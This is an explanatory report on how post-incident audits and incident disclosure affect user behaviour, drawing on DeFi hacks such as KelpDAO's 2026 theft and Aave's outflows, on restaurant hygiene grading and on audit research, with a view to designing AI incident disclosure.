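# Post-incident audits in finance, user behaviour and the design of mandatory AI incident disclosure

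## What are post-incident audits and incident disclosure, and how could they change what users do?

A post-incident audit is a published examination of an incident, such as a theft of deposits or a leak of customer data, by someone other than the operator of the affected service. Incident disclosure is the broader practice of telling users, investors or the public about an incident. Banks, listed companies and cryptocurrency platforms have years of experience with disclosure, and researchers now propose related systems for artificial intelligence. One reason, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), is that audits before an AI model's release may not prevent every incident, since a model can have abilities that nobody expected.

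When an incident is disclosed, depositors might move their money, investors might sell, and users of an AI system might switch to a competitor or check its answers more carefully. Disclosure can have these effects only if it reaches people who understand it, believe it and have a workable alternative. It is harder to establish whether an audit adds to the effect of the incident itself, because many users have already made up their minds by the time the audit appears.

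### How a DeFi deposit differs from a bank deposit

Researchers can observe depositors unusually clearly in decentralised finance, or DeFi, because its accounts are public on a blockchain, a ledger that a network of computers maintains together without a central authority. A smart contract is a program on that ledger that carries out the terms of an agreement automatically, without approval from a bank employee. A DeFi protocol is a financial service, such as lending or exchange, that runs on smart contracts. In a lending protocol, depositors transfer cryptocurrency to the program and earn interest, while borrowers put up their own holdings as collateral. If the collateral loses too much value, the program sells it.

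A protocol's total value locked (TVL) is the dollar value of all the assets in it. *Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025) compares TVL to a bank's total deposits. If an insured bank fails, a public scheme repays its depositors up to a legal limit, but DeFi depositors normally have no such guarantee. They bear most of the immediate loss from a theft, and they rarely get the money back because nobody can reverse a blockchain transaction. The more than 300 breaches in the paper's data cost over $20 million each on average.

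Euler Finance, a large lending protocol, lost ten times that amount in March 2023. The attacker took out a flash loan (a loan taken and repaid within a single transaction), used it to distort the collateral ratios the program relied on, and drained the funds. A depositor who hears of such an event has good reason to withdraw before reading the explanation. Most bank customers have less reason to do so because their deposits are insured.

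### Who writes what, and who gets to read it

Information about the safety of a service can come in four kinds of document.

| Document | Who writes it | Who pays | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-launch audit | An outside security firm | The developers, usually a fixed fee | Usually anyone, though publication is voluntary |
| Post-mortem | The operator | The operator | Anyone the operator chooses, often the public |
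| Post-incident audit | A party other than the operator | The operator, the investigating firm or a public body | The public |
| Regulator's finding | A public authority | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | The public if the authority publishes it, otherwise the authority and the operator |

In a pre-launch audit, reviewers read the code, run it in a controlled environment, rank the flaws by severity and test again after the developers make repairs. Their fee generally does not depend on the verdict, but they need no licence and the trade has no universally accepted standard. Many protocols also pay bounty hunters, independent researchers who earn more for more serious flaws and do most of their work after launch.

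Whoever writes a post-mortem knows more about the incident than anyone else and has the most to lose by disclosing it. Outside investigators may not share that conflict, but they can have interests of their own. In August 2021 a hacker took about $600 million from the PolyNetwork platform and later returned most of it. Landsman and colleagues followed the market shares of three large security firms after the hack. CertiK quickly issued detailed forensic reports, and its share recovered fast. PeckShield posted prominent social media updates and gained only briefly, while Hacken kept a low profile and lost more of its share. Three firms and one hack can't establish a general rule, but the commercial motive for publishing is clear.

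Unlike a private investigator, a regulator can often compel an operator to hand over records. But the regulator's findings usually address whether the operator broke a rule, and an operator can lose large amounts of other people's money without breaking any rules.

The difference between incident reporting and incident disclosure is relevant to all four documents. Reporting means telling an authority, often in confidence, while disclosure means telling users, investors or the public. An incident can be reported without being disclosed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a common framework of 29 criteria for reporting AI incidents. It should help policymakers identify high-risk systems and assess risks, but it is not a guide for buyers.

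American medicine has already debated whether error reports should be public. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, reported that errors in US hospitals killed at least 44,000 people a year. It recommended that hospitals disclose serious errors publicly so that patients could choose safer hospitals. Doctors objected that public reports would lead physicians to hide mistakes for fear of liability, and hospital executives thought confidential reports would be more productive. *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age* recounts how their coalition kept the disclosure bill from getting out of committee. The doctors' objection was self-interested but had some merit, since a reporting system depends on people volunteering facts that few others know. However, patients cannot use confidential reports to choose a safer hospital.

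### The chain from disclosure to behaviour

That account of the hospital dispute comes from *Full Disclosure* (2007), an influential book by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil on when public information changes conduct. The three had worked out its core ideas with Elena Fagotto in *The Political Economy of Transparency* (2004), which describes an "action cycle" in which a legal mandate produces new information, users perceive it, weigh it and act, and the disclosing organisation notices and responds. If any step fails, the cycle stops.

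To act on an incident disclosure, users must receive the information, understand it, believe it, find it relevant and have an alternative.

The first two steps are easy for diners in Los Angeles County. Restaurants there have had to post a hygiene grade from A to C in the window since 1998, according to *What Makes Transparency Work?* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2007), another chapter of the book. Diners see the grade when they are choosing where to eat, and they need no training to read it. Records of disciplinary action against doctors, by contrast, have sometimes been scattered across county courthouses. Even familiar labels can be hard to understand. According to the 2004 paper, most American shoppers do not know what "protein" or "calorie" means. Few users, then, will read a forensic report on a smart contract, but they may not have to. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung,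 2013) points out that third parties can translate complex information into something usable, as consumer groups do when they rank airlines.

The action cycle has no separate step for belief, though Fung and colleagues note that ratings depend on whether people trust the rater. It should have one for incidents, because the operator is usually the first to explain what happened and users have reason to discount that explanation. If an independent audit contributes something distinctive, it is probably an explanation that users are more likely to believe.

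Disclosure often fails because people do not find the information relevant or lack alternatives. Habitual jaywalkers would probably ignore statistics on jaywalking injuries. In some workplaces, workers presumably did read the labels on hazardous substances, but the labels had little impact, partly because workers could not easily change jobs or do much to improve their conditions. Economists and political scientists call leaving "exit" and trying to improve conditions "voice".

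In the last link, the operator must notice that users have changed their behaviour, work out why, and be able to respond. A carmaker that loses sales because of bad rollover ratings needs three to four years to bring out a new design. Some organisations act before disclosure, as when chemical manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first public figures on their releases. An improvement by the operator therefore does not prove that any users changed their behaviour.

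Restaurant hygiene also provides a case in which disclosure influenced both diners and restaurants. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a collaboration with the review site Yelp and the City of San Francisco. After Yelp displayed the city's hygiene scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 per cent relative to higher-scoring ones. A warning message on the low scorers' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 per cent, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive a second. Conditions were very favourable, because diners were already comparing restaurants and could easily choose another.

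Disclosure can change users' behaviour without improving it. Fung and colleagues distinguish a policy's effects from its effectiveness with the example of a shopper who uses nutrition labels to pick biscuits low in calories but high in saturated fat. The label has changed what the shopper buys but has not lowered their risk of heart disease, which was its purpose. Users are prone to this kind of error after incidents. Many people exaggerate the danger of flying with whichever airline had the latest major accident, even when official safety figures are available. A user who leaves a service that disclosed its incident for one that concealed a worse incident is also worse off.

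Users can also respond without leaving. They can use a service less, for example by keeping a smaller balance, or use it more carefully, for example by checking an AI system's answers before relying on them. They can demand a remedy, such as a refund or a repair. They can also do nothing, which may be sensible for someone who expects compensation or has no better alternative, but may also mean that they never heard the news. Deposit figures do not distinguish between these reasons for doing nothing, and they do not show whether users are taking more care.

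### Separating the audit from the incident

Suppose a protocol holds $100 million and a thief takes $20 million. The price of the remaining assets then falls by 10 per cent, which removes another $8 million, and depositors withdraw $12 million. Total value locked (TVL) has fallen by 40 per cent to $60 million, but withdrawals account for only 12 of those 40 percentage points. Over the following weeks, the operator publishes a post-mortem, promises compensation and releases an outside audit, while the press loses interest. TVL climbs back to $75 million. We cannot tell from these figures how much of the recovery the audit caused, because several possible causes arrived close together and only one outcome is visible. Economists call this an identification problem.

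Operators choose whether to commission an audit, which makes the effect of audits harder to measure. In Landsman and colleagues' raw data, protocols with a pre-launch audit were more likely to be hacked than protocols without one, presumably because developers of risky and complex protocols were more likely to seek an audit. After statistical corrections for this, having any audit was not reliably linked to lower risk, but having one from a leading firm was. Post-incident audits pose the same difficulty, since the operators who commission them may differ from those who do not.

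One way to deal with timing is the event study, which measures how a price moved around the date of some news against what it would otherwise have done. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the usual procedure. Say a bank announces a data breach on a day when the stock market falls by 1 per cent. Over the previous 120 trading days (the estimation window) the bank's shares moved on average by 1.2 per cent for each 1 per cent move in the market, with no drift of their own. Their normal return for the day is therefore −1.2 per cent. If they actually fall by 5 per cent, the abnormal return is the difference:

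−5 − (1.2 × −1) = −3.8 per cent

The same arithmetic works for deposits, with a forecast of deposits in place of the normal return. Researchers usually study an event window that includes at least the day of the announcement and the day after, and the result includes the effects of anything else that happens in that window. If the bank announces the breach and a compensation plan together, the −3.8 per cent reflects both. The method also does not detect news that investors have already priced in, so a thorough audit that confirms what they believed would produce an abnormal return near zero.

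Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group. In a hypothetical example, two groups of hacked protocols each have an average TVL of $60 million a month after the hack. Operators in one group then publish post-incident audits, and operators in the other do not. Three months later, the audited protocols average $75 million and the unaudited ones $68 million. The audited protocols gained an average of $15 million and the unaudited ones $8 million, so the estimated effect of the audits is $15 million − $8 million = $7 million per protocol.

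That subtraction is valid only if the two groups would have recovered equally without any audits. This assumption is usually called parallel trends (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026, *Difference-in-Differences Designs*). It is hard to meet here because an operator that can afford an audit may also be able to afford to repay depositors, in which case part of the $7 million is the effect of the refunds. The subtraction also requires that depositors did not react in advance. If the operator announced the audit weeks earlier and depositors responded to the announcement, the effect should be measured from the announcement date.

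The estimated effect of the Los Angeles restaurant grades depended heavily on the choice of comparison group. Early research compared the county with the rest of California and credited the grades with a 20 per cent fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which *Full Disclosure* took as a clear sign that they worked. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital records from 5 years to 26. They found that one of the state's largest salmonella outbreaks had struck Southern California before the grades were introduced, so illness was already falling across the region. When they applied the original method to Southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading, they found nearly the same apparent effect.

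Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original result in a reply under the same title. They reported that the decline held up when compared with California as a whole and was pronounced when compared with the centre and north of the state, but was insignificant when compared with the rest of Southern California. That last comparison is hard to set aside because the neighbouring counties had been through the same outbreak, and the claim about illness now looks weak. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the separate findings that diners favoured A-graded restaurants and that inspection scores rose, so those are unaffected. Their check can also be applied to hacked protocols, by assigning an imaginary audit date to some that never had an audit and testing whether deposits "recover" after it in the same way.

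## Do people withdraw their money from a DeFi protocol after a hack?

Many people withdraw their money quickly after a hack. After a thief took about $292 million from the DeFi protocol KelpDAO in April 2026, depositors also withdrew billions of dollars from lenders whose code had worked as intended. It is harder to say how much of that money they withdrew because of the hack, how much came back, and whether they were right to withdraw it.

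### The theft from KelpDAO

KelpDAO takes deposits of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and uses them to earn a yield. Depositors receive a token called rsETH, which they can sell or use as collateral elsewhere. To make rsETH usable on other blockchains, KelpDAO ran a bridge, a program that locked rsETH on Ethereum and issued an equal number of copies on another chain. When a holder destroyed a copy, the bridge released the original.

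The bridge relied on a single outside verifier to confirm that a holder had destroyed a copy. On 18 April the attacker fed that verifier false data, causing it to approve a forged message, and the bridge released 116,500 rsETH. Published estimates of the loss range from $292 million to $294 million. According to *Lessons Not Learned* (2026), auditors had reviewed the bridge's contracts repeatedly, and the weakness was the choice to rely on one verifier. Any depositor could have found that setting on the blockchain before the theft, but few would have known to look for it.

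The attacker took most of the stolen tokens to Aave, the largest DeFi lender. Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026), written by the protocol's service providers, traces 89,567 rsETH, worth about $221 million, to collateral deposits on Aave. The attacker borrowed about $193 million against this collateral, nearly all in wrapped ether, a tradable form of ether. Aave's programs had followed their rules. But rsETH now had too little ether behind it, and if the collateral proved to be worth less than the loans, the people who had lent the ether would bear the loss.

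The size of that loss depended on how KelpDAO divided the damage among holders of rsETH. If it spread the damage over all of them, each token would lose about 15 per cent of its value and Aave would be short by $123.7 million. If it confined the damage to the copies of rsETH on other blockchains, those copies would lose about 74 per cent of their value and Aave would be short by $230.1 million.

### How much money left, and over what period

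Aave stopped accepting rsETH about an hour and a half after the theft, but depositors of other assets could still withdraw whatever borrowers had not taken. A DeFi lender lends out most of its deposits, so this reserve is small. By 20 April, Aave's pools on five blockchains each had less than $20 of wrapped ether left, and borrowers held the rest. The pools for the two main stablecoins (tokens meant to stay at one dollar) also emptied, and Index.vn put the amount their depositors could not withdraw at more than $5.1 billion.

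The published figures for the outflow look contradictory. DL News' *Investors pull $15bn from DeFi as latest hack sparks security fears* gives $15 billion for all of DeFi, while Oramas (2026), in *Aave Hit by $15B Outflows as Kelp DAO Exploit Sparks DeFi Liquidity*, attributes the same amount to Aave alone. The periods also differ. Value the Markets' *Analysis of Aave's Total Value Locked Decline Amid KelpDAO Exploit* covers the first two days, and the DL News article covers a somewhat longer period.

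| Period after the hack | What fell | By how much | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | TVL of all DeFi protocols | $13.2 billion, to $86.3 billion | Value the Markets |
| 2 days | Aave's TVL | $8.45 billion, to $17.9 billion | Value the Markets |
| 3.5 days | Aave's deposits, including money it had lent out | $15.1 billion | Oramas |
| Several days | TVL of all DeFi protocols | More than $15 billion | DL News |

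The figures differ mostly because they use different definitions. Oramas's $15.1 billion counts everything depositors were owed, whereas the usual TVL figure for a lender subtracts money out on loan. On that narrower measure, Oramas reports that Aave's TVL fell by only $7.8 billion.

KelpDAO was also not the only victim in April. Thieves had taken $285 million from the trading platform Drift on 1 April, and the research arm of Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, attributed about $13 billion of outflows to all of that month's hacks combined, according to BanklessTimes' *Binance Research Flags Record April DeFi Hacks, Triggering $13B Liquidity Exodus* (2026).

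Some of the money left protocols that had little or nothing to do with rsETH. Deposits at the lender Morpho fell by $1.7 billion, although its chief executive told The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site, that its exposure was about $1 million in two isolated markets. Deposits at Kamino, a lender on the separate Solana blockchain, fell by about $280 million. Kamino's depositors may have feared a similar attack or needed cash they could not get out of Aave.

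*Liquidity Risks in Lending Protocols* (2022) looked at the week after each of the most severe DeFi hacks of 2020 to 2022, none of which hit Aave, and found that Aave's revenue rose. The paper attributes this to users choosing Aave over the hacked protocols. Revenue is an imperfect sign of that, since it also rises when borrowers pay more interest. Users could hardly turn to Aave for safety in April 2026, when it was holding the stolen collateral.

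### Why total value locked misleads

Because TVL is a dollar value, it falls when token prices fall, even if nobody withdraws anything.

Suppose a protocol's TVL drops from $100 million to $70 million while the prices of its tokens fall by 10 per cent. To find out how much depositors took, value the remaining tokens at the old prices:

$70 million ÷ 0.9 = $77.8 million

Withdrawals account for about $22 million of the $30 million drop, with the tokens valued at their price before it fell. The other $8 million comes from the lower price of the tokens that stayed. If a thief took part of the $22 million, that amount must be subtracted too. A protocol that holds several kinds of token needs a separate calculation for each, because a stablecoin should keep its price while ether loses a tenth.

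*Piercing the Veil of TVL* (2024) describes a further problem, double counting. If someone deposits $100 of ether with KelpDAO and then deposits the rsETH they receive for it in Aave, TVL across DeFi rises by $200. When that person withdraws both deposits, TVL falls by $200, though only $100 has left DeFi.

Borrowing inflates a lender's gross deposits in a similar way. Many Aave users deposit a token such as rsETH, borrow ether against it, exchange the ether for more rsETH and deposit that too. A user with $10 million of their own and $40 million of loans adds $50 million to total deposits. Closing the position removes the full $50 million, but the user gets back only $10 million. According to monthly figures from the data site Aavescan, deposits in Aave V3, the protocol's main version, fell by $15.7 billion between 1 April and 1 May, and outstanding loans fell by $5.4 billion. Deposits net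 of loans therefore fell by about $10.4 billion, before any correction for prices.

*Towards Verifiability of Total Value Locked (TVL) in Decentralized Finance* (2025) points out that few researchers have examined how data providers compute TVL, even though many studies use it.

### A rational run or a panic?

A depositor can have good reason to withdraw even when the expected loss is small. Suppose a pool owes its depositors $100 million and has a $10 million shortfall. If everyone stays, each loses 10 per cent. If depositors owed half the money withdraw in full, the rest bear the whole shortfall and lose 20 per cent. A commenter on Aave's forum made this argument against reopening the ether pool, adding that users with bots could watch for each loan repayment and withdraw the money at once, which ordinary depositors could not do.

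Depositors had more reason to withdraw from some Aave markets than from others. In the worse of the two scenarios for each market, lenders of wrapped ether faced a shortfall of 1.5 per cent on the main Ethereum market and 71 per cent on the much smaller market on the Mantle blockchain. Withdrawing was therefore sensible for depositors on Mantle, and also for people who had staked wrapped ether in Aave's safety fund, which could be used to cover losses on the main market. By 20 April, the owners of about 80 per cent of the money in that fund had started the 20-day notice period for withdrawing it.

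Withdrawals by stablecoin lenders are harder to explain, because Aave's highest estimate of the total shortfall in USDC, one of the two large stablecoins, was $2,564. But depositors whose ether was stuck could borrow stablecoins against it until Aave stopped this on 20 April, so stablecoin lenders who expected such borrowing had reason to withdraw before the pool emptied.

The clearest sign of panic is the discount that some depositors accepted to get out. Crypto India Magazine's *KelpDAO rsETH Exploit Triggers $9 Billion Aave Bank Run* reports that early sellers of locked ether deposits took about 23 per cent less than face value. If those deposits were on the main Ethereum market, the sellers gave up around 15 times the loss that Aave later estimated. But they may not have had that estimate when they sold, and anyone with a loan to repay elsewhere might have needed cash even at a steep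 discount. Other protocols then took less than 24 hours to build a way for depositors to exit at a discount of about 2.2 per cent.

After the hack, interest rates on Aave gave lenders more reason to stay in some pools and less in others. High rates normally draw deposits back into an empty pool, and the cost of borrowing stablecoins rose from 3.4 to 14 per cent, according to Whale Alert's *KelpDAO exploit leaves ~89.5K ETH unresolved as Aave-led ‘DeFi United’ coordinates recoveries* (2026). But Aave cut the rate that borrowers of wrapped ether paid when the pool was fully lent out. On four smaller blockchains, that rate fell from between 8.5 and 10.5 per cent to 3 per cent. The cut protected borrowers from ruinous interest, but it also reduced the reward for lenders who stayed.

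*Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) applies the theory of bank runs to DeFi and argues that runs should be sharper there because everyone can see the same ledger. But not everyone who sees the ledger can understand it. In *The Price of Processing*, Azar, Olivas and Sinha (2025) compared the time of the first malicious transaction in DeFi hacks with the time of the public announcement. They studied governance tokens, which carry votes over a protocol and trade much like shares. These fell by about 27 per cent on average within 24 hours, and roughly 36 per cent of the fall came before the announcement, as people who could read the ledger, or who paid someone to watch it, sold first.

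The deposit figures cannot confirm that large depositors get their money out while small ones get stuck. Aave counted 6,077 suppliers of wrapped ether on five blockchains, with collateral of $4.87 billion, an average of about $800,000 each. With an average that high, total value locked (TVL) mostly tracks the large holders, and thousands of small depositors could stay or leave without changing it much. Blockchain accounts also don't carry their owners' names, and one person can hold many.

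### How much had come back by late 2026

Other DeFi organisations joined Aave in DeFi United, an effort to restore the missing backing of rsETH. Goverland (2026), a site that hosts governance proposals, lists EtherFi, Lido and Mantle among the early contributors. AMBCrypto later reported that KelpDAO and Aave had begun to replace about 117,132 rsETH in phases, slightly more than the thief took.

Deposits in Aave V3 had not recovered by July. They fell from $43.1 billion on 1 April to $27.4 billion on 1 May and $23.3 billion on 1 July. *Aave Rebuilds Function After Kelp Shock, but Not Its Old Depth* (2026), a 1 July analysis using data from a different provider, found that the main pools were working normally again but that deposits and loans were still almost 50% below their levels before the hack. Users had left $703 million of rsETH in Aave's main market, but almost nobody was borrowing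 it.

By 1 October deposits had climbed to $32.0 billion, recovering about 44 per cent of the fall since April. They then dropped again, to $27.9 billion on 1 November and $27.6 billion later that month. On these figures, only about a fifth of the lost dollar value had returned by late 2026. A different hack may explain part of the autumn fall. EconoTimes' *Aave (AAVE) Falls 5.67% as Protocol Freezes Markets After Binance Incident* (2026) reports that Aave temporarily blocked new deposits and loans after a theft from Binance on 29 October.

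The fall in ether's price explains only about $1.2 billion of the $15.5 billion gap. Aave valued wrapped ether at about $2,320 in its April report, and the price on 11 November was $2,072, according to Basis Desk's *Aave V3 Core Proposes Freezing $1.33B in Long-Tail Collateral* (2026). Aave held about $10.4 billion in ether and related tokens in November, which would have been worth about $11.6 billion at the April price. Another $2.1 billion was in other versions of Aave, and some of that may have moved from V3.

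A bigger worry is that comparing later deposits with those on 1 April may overstate the hack's effect. Aave V3's deposits had already fallen from $54.8 billion on 1 January to $43.1 billion on 1 April, with $8.6 billion of that fall in February alone, and whatever caused this may have continued into the summer. The speed of the fall in the days after 18 April is good evidence that the hack caused it, but the low level in November is much weaker evidence of the hack's effect.

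### Do hacked protocols ever recover?

Protocols that were hacked directly appear to have fared far worse than Aave, which was not itself hacked. *Most DeFi Protocols Fade After They're Hacked, Analysis Shows* (Fernau, The Defiant, April 2023) looked at the five largest DeFi hacks by dollar value, which hit Beanstalk, CREAM, BonqDAO, BadgerDAO and Mango Markets. Total value locked (TVL) had fallen by at least 96 per cent at all five.

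A falling market cannot account for that because, as Fernau notes, the TVL of DeFi as a whole fell much less over the same periods. If the whole market had fallen by 44 per cent, for example, a typical protocol would have kept 56 per cent of its deposits. A protocol that kept only 4 per cent would still have been left with a share 93 per cent smaller than that.

Selection bias is a more serious objection. The five largest hacks are the ones most likely to destroy a protocol, and at CREAM the attacker drained everything available to lend, so much of the collapse came from the theft itself rather than from depositors withdrawing. Fernau left out bridges, centralised exchanges and flaws that cost users nothing. The survey also lacks a comparison with similar protocols that weren't hacked, many of which may also have declined after the 2021 boom.

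Protocols survive smaller thefts more easily. Thorchain, an exchange that works across blockchains, lost $8 million and $5 million in two attacks in July 2021. By April 2023 its TVL was down 56 per cent, against 44 per cent for DeFi as a whole, leaving it about 21 per cent lower than if it had matched the market. Badger, by contrast, kept releasing new products but still struggled to attract deposits. A spokesperson for Nexus Mutual, which sells cover against such losses, told Fernau that repaying users quickly helps a protocol stay viable.

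If recovering stolen funds brings depositors back, Euler had the best chance, since it recovered nearly all of the roughly $200 million it lost in March 2023. Even so, its governance token fell by about 28 per cent in the weeks after it announced the recovery. Euler was still operating in 2026. *Bottlenecked* (2026), a paper on the cost of protecting DeFi lending, cites Euler's documentation for its current lending markets and a company retrospective on the first quarter of that year. Staying in business for three years is an achievement in this industry, but it doesn't show that the depositors who left came back.

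### What token prices can add

Economists have studied token prices after hacks much more closely than deposits. *The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (Kitzler, Paquet-Clouston and Haslhofer, 2025) compares the governance tokens of hacked protocols with similar tokens that had moved in step with them beforehand. Of 22 crimes between 2020 and 2022, 12 led to a statistically significant fall in price, averaging about 14 per cent. Trading volume rose significantly after 15. The paper estimates that the tokens lost at least $1.3 billion in market value, about three times what the criminals took directly.

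The 14 per cent is smaller than the 27 per cent that Azar and colleagues found, even though it averages only the events with a clear effect. The two studies cover different periods and different hacks. Kitzler and colleagues started with a database of more than 1,000 DeFi crimes but kept only 22, because they needed protocols with a governance token and enough trading on one exchange. These requirements excluded most small projects and outright frauds.

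Neither price study measures withdrawals. A governance token can lose a quarter of its value because investors expect lower fees or a costly refund, even if no depositor withdraws. Depositors can also leave a protocol that has no governance token. Unlike the deposit figures, the price studies have a comparison group. The same design would work for deposits, measured in token quantities instead of dollar values.

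### Why many victims stay in DeFi

Deposit figures also don't show why people stay. Liu, Huh and colleagues (2024), in *I Experienced More than 10 DeFi Scams*, interviewed 14 DeFi users, 11 of them victims of a hack or scam, and then surveyed 493 users in the United States in 2023. The survey sample was 82 per cent male, and 77 per cent had a degree. Fifty-eight respondents had experienced at least one hack and 73 at least one scam, such as a "rug pull", in which a project's founders disappear with the deposits. Scam victims had experienced an average of 4.7 scams, though a few people with very high counts raised the average.

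Among scam victims, 27 per cent disconnected their wallet from the service and 21 per cent revoked its permission to move their tokens. Some 26 per cent of scam victims did nothing, as did 14 per cent of hack victims. About 16 per cent of scam victims invested more and turned to other DeFi services to win back their losses quickly.

Half of the hack victims said their view of DeFi had not changed or had become more favourable. When asked why, 16 of these 29 people said they had been willing to take the risk, 12 said they were making regular profits, and 11 blamed themselves. One interviewee who had lost about $4,700 in a rug pull said his belief in cryptocurrency had grown stronger because he had made good money from it.

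Liu and colleagues compare this behaviour to gambling and conclude that most victims do not learn from experience. Their data do not establish this because, as they acknowledge, they did not ask about overall profits. Someone who has earned $50,000 and lost $4,700 may be right to carry on. Victims were somewhat more likely than other users to revoke permissions and to spread their holdings over several wallets. The overall difference in precautions was not statistically significant, but the survey included so few victims that it could easily have missed a real difference.

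The survey's recruitment method matters more, because respondents had to describe themselves as DeFi users and name the application they used most. A victim who had given up on DeFi would probably not have qualified. One interviewee had lost trust and stopped using these applications. The survey is therefore good evidence of why some victims stay, but not of what share leave. Its results are also compatible with the collapse of deposits at hacked protocols, because a victim can move to a rival lender without leaving DeFi.

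## Does an independent audit win users, or win them back?

DeFi protocols tend to attract more money if their developers had the code audited before any incident. It is much less clear that an independent audit brings depositors back after a hack, because nearly all the research concerns pre-launch audits. That research still suggests what users infer from an outsider's verdict and how far they should trust it.

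### How the market responds to an audit

*Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Assurance* (Bourveau, Brendel and Schoenfeld, 2023) covers 5,343 smart contract audit reports and measures token prices around the release of 483 of them. Over two days, the tokens gained on average about 10 per cent more than the market. The published version covers more reports but has prices for only 303 releases. Its tokens gained between 2.2 and 3.4 per cent more than Bitcoin over three windows of different lengths, and the gain is not statistically significant in one of them. The estimate shrank by two thirds between versions, so it probably depends heavily on which tokens are in the sample.

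Even the smaller gain looks large compared with the price of an audit. Before adjusting for Bitcoin, the median project gained about $1 million in market value, while audits typically cost between $250 and $15,000. If any project could buy such a gain, nearly all would, yet fewer than half of the protocols that Landsman and colleagues studied had an audit before launch. Part of the gain may come from other good news around the time of the audit. Auditors told Bourveau and colleagues that protocols usually seek an audit before a launch or fundraising campaign, or after a major code update.

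Token prices are only an indirect guide to deposits. Bhambhwani and Huang (2023), in *Auditing decentralized finance*, found that total value locked (TVL) in 316 of the largest protocols rose significantly after a first audit, especially if the auditor was high-quality. Bourveau and colleagues put the average rise in that study at $35 million for a first audit and $9 million for each further one. But many protocols have their first audit around launch, when deposits are growing anyway, so some of the $35 million would probably have come without the audit.

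When the stablecoin TerraUSD collapsed in May 2022, total value locked (TVL) across DeFi fell by almost 65 per cent. Bhambhwani and Huang found that protocols with more and better auditors lost less. Safer code is unlikely to be the reason, because the collapse did not involve flaws in those protocols' code. Either the audits reassured depositors, or well-audited protocols were also larger and better run.

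Knechel, Maex and Park, in *The Role of Auditor Reputation in an Emerging Audit Marketplace*, reduced this problem by following the same protocols over time. They found that TVL grew after an audit. When they repeated the analysis with token prices, they found that in the three months after an audit, a protocol's token traded about 20 per cent higher than the protocol's own average and general market conditions would predict. Audits that were still one to three months away had no clear association with the price. This counts against the explanation that developers simply commission audits when their protocol is already growing, but it does not rule out that they release an audit and an improved product together.

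The gain also depended on the auditor. Tokens rose by about 29 per cent after audits with long reports and about 11 per cent after audits with short ones. They rose by about 30 per cent when other people on Twitter mentioned the auditor often, but only about 4 per cent when they did not. How often the auditor itself posted made no clear difference. Investors therefore seem to reward an auditor's fame about as much as a report's thoroughness, or at least its length.

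### What users take from a report

Few depositors could judge an audit by reading it. Feng, Hitsch and colleagues interviewed DeFi users for *DeFi Auditing* and found that they did not know most of the steps in an audit. Users thought audits were necessary, partly because people without technical training have no other way to learn about security problems. But some found the reports too technical to follow. Others could not find specific information they were looking for, because the report was too abstract or the auditors had not covered it.

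Most of the interviewees also doubted that audits worked well. They complained that quality varied between firms, that no audit could cover every flaw, and that auditors concentrated on technical faults while neglecting the business logic (a lending program can run exactly as written and still accept bad collateral). These criticisms are reasonable, and they make it harder to explain why markets respond so favourably to audits. The people who move prices and large deposits may be better informed than the typical user. Or users may treat an audit as a minimum requirement, so that having one helps a protocol even among people who expect little from it.

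The complaint about uneven quality has good support. In the published version of their paper, Bourveau and colleagues found that auditors ranked top quality by an outside source reported more than nine problems per audit on average, while the rest reported fewer than one. TechRate, a low-cost firm whose prices start at $250, did about a fifth of the audits in the data, and its reports listed no problems. Protocols can advertise themselves as "audited" whether they paid for a quick scan or for weeks of expert review.

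Token prices, however, rose by about the same amount whether an audit had found many problems or few. This doesn't necessarily mean that investors ignored the reports, because a long list of flaws may indicate a careful auditor, and developers fix most of the serious ones before the report comes out. Prices rose reliably only when the report referred to an industry guideline or a list of known weaknesses, which is easy to check. Together with the effect of the auditor's fame, this suggests that users and investors treat an audit mostly as a mark of approval and consider who gave it.

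### Are audited protocols safer?

An audit badge is useful to depositors only if it separates safer protocols from riskier ones. To examine this, Feng and colleagues reviewed the audit reports of 43 projects that attackers later exploited.

| What the audit report had said about the flaw | Projects |
|---|---|
| The auditors reported it | 7 |
| The auditors looked for that kind of flaw but did not find it | 11 |
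| The report did not mention it | 25 |

The auditors reported the flaw in seven of the 43 cases. The developers had fixed it in only two of these, partly fixed it in one and left it alone in three, while the outcome of the last was unclear. A depositor who read the report closely might have been warned in some of these seven cases, but would have found no warning in the other 36. KelpDAO's reliance on a single verifier was a similar gap.

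We cannot judge from these 43 cases how well audits work overall, because they are all failures. Any thefts that audits prevented would not appear in the table. To estimate the benefit, we would have to compare audited and unaudited protocols, including the ones that nobody hacked.

Landsman and colleagues compared audited and unaudited protocols, using nearly 10,000 audit reports and 4,108 protocols that launched between 2020 and 2025. Even after controlling for a list of protocol features, they found that the odds of a hack were about 36 per cent higher for audited protocols.

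The audited and unaudited protocols were very different to begin with. About 25 per cent of audited protocols relied on an oracle, a service that feeds outside data such as prices into a smart contract, compared with about 12 per cent of unaudited ones. Audited protocols were also twice as likely to run on several blockchains, and their typical deposits shortly after launch were about four times as large. These features give attackers more ways in or more to steal.

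The researchers tried several corrections, which do not all agree.

| Method | Any audit, compared with none | A leading auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Controls for protocol features only | More hacks | More hacks |
| Matching similar protocols | No clear difference | Not tested |
| FBI warning as an outside push | No clear difference | Not tested |
| Correction for who chooses to be audited | Not tested | No clear difference |
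| Release of ChatGPT as an outside push | Not tested | Fewer hacks |
| Differences between blockchains as an outside push | Not tested | Fewer hacks |

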